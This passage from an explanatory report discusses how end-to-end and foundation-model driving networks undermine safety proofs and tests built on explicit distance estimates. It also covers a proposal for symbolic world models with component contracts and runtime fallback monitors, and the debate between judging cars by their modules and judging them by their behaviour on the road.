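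ERATO connected the disciplines most completely, going from a safety goal through a proof to a rule that a car can check. It did so by leaving out perception, where the practitioners report most of their trouble.

### Networks with nothing to hand over

The chain in the braking example depends on a distance in metres. Conventional driving software produces one because separate components detect objects, plan a path and control the brakes. An end-to-end network turns camera pictures directly into driving commands. Its internal values may represent the pedestrian's distance, but the network need not output it. Without that output, control engineers have no estimate to set a 2 m limit on, statisticians have no distance error to measure, and the proof lacks its main assumption. Engineers could train the network to output a distance as well, but the braking command might not depend on it.

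Foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, make this harder. Some, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, combine images and language to produce actions. Their possible behaviour is so varied that engineers struggle even to specify it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers patterns for arguing that such driving systems are safe, based on the SimLingo model.

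The safety engineers' budget still applies to an end-to-end car, and statisticians can still test the whole car. But without results about its parts, they would have to test it in the full 3 million emergencies without a failure.

### A proposal to restore the interfaces

Zheng and colleagues propose that engineers build explicit interfaces around foundation models. The model would not control the car directly. It would help to build a symbolic world model, which is a description of objects, positions and relationships that other software can read and check. For the pedestrian, an entry might look like this:

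- **Object:** pedestrian (or "unknown obstacle")
- **Distance:** 24 m, measured from the front bumper
- **Error:** at most 2 m in every picture (a limit, not an average)
- **Time:** 0.1 s ago
- **Source:** front camera, network version 12
- **Valid in:** daylight without fog

An entry like this would label the figure as an average or a limit, which would expose the confusion between the two. Each component would also have a contract listing its assumptions and required outputs, so engineers could check whether one component's output satisfies the next one's assumptions. If a new network met the same contract as the old one, they might not have to verify the whole car again. During operation, a monitor would check the contracts and trigger a Simplex-style fallback if an assumption failed.

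The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that the complete scheme works. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge its central weakness, which is that if the model leaves a pedestrian out of the description, all the later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a false picture of the scene. Statisticians still have to establish whether a claim such as "at most 2 m" in an entry is true, and someone still has to decide what counts as a pedestrian.

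Explicit interfaces have other drawbacks. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) notes that industrial systems assembled from separately designed modules pass errors from one module to the next and have no formal guarantee about their overall behaviour. It describes a range of possible interfaces, from a network's internal values, which capture a lot of detail but are hard to inspect, to purely symbolic descriptions, which are unambiguous but often have to be specified by hand.

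### The case for judging behaviour

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that interfaces between modules discard details that help a car drive well. The entry above omits that the pedestrian is looking at her phone and leaning towards the road, unless someone thought to include those details. Supporters also argue that training modules separately improves each module's own score, whereas end-to-end training can improve the driving itself. In their view, people should judge an automated car as they judge a human driver, by what it does on the road.

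The model-car experiment by Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco gives each side some support. With the real car, the end-to-end system did better than the modular one on the hard test but worse in the new room. The samples are tiny, but the results fit the worry that an end-to-end network can drive well in familiar surroundings and fail in new ones. The Dagstuhl participants left open how to balance end-to-end performance against a design that engineers can explain.

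Behaviour should be the final test of either design, because a car that keeps hitting people is unsafe even if its interfaces are clear. But evidence from the road comes late, and a new release may invalidate some of it. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would need more than a year on one version to pass RAND's test for deaths. Interfaces let engineers gather evidence about the parts before release and make it easier to find the faulty part after a crash.

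The two approaches can also be combined by letting an end-to-end network drive while a separate safety layer, with its own sensors and explicit distances, stops the car when necessary. The six disciplines then need a complete chain of evidence only for the safety layer, which is much simpler than the network. But the guarantee covers only what that layer can handle. The proof for Synergistic Simplex, for example, assumes stationary obstacles, so the safety case for a pedestrian who walks into the road would still depend on how well the end-to-end network behaves.
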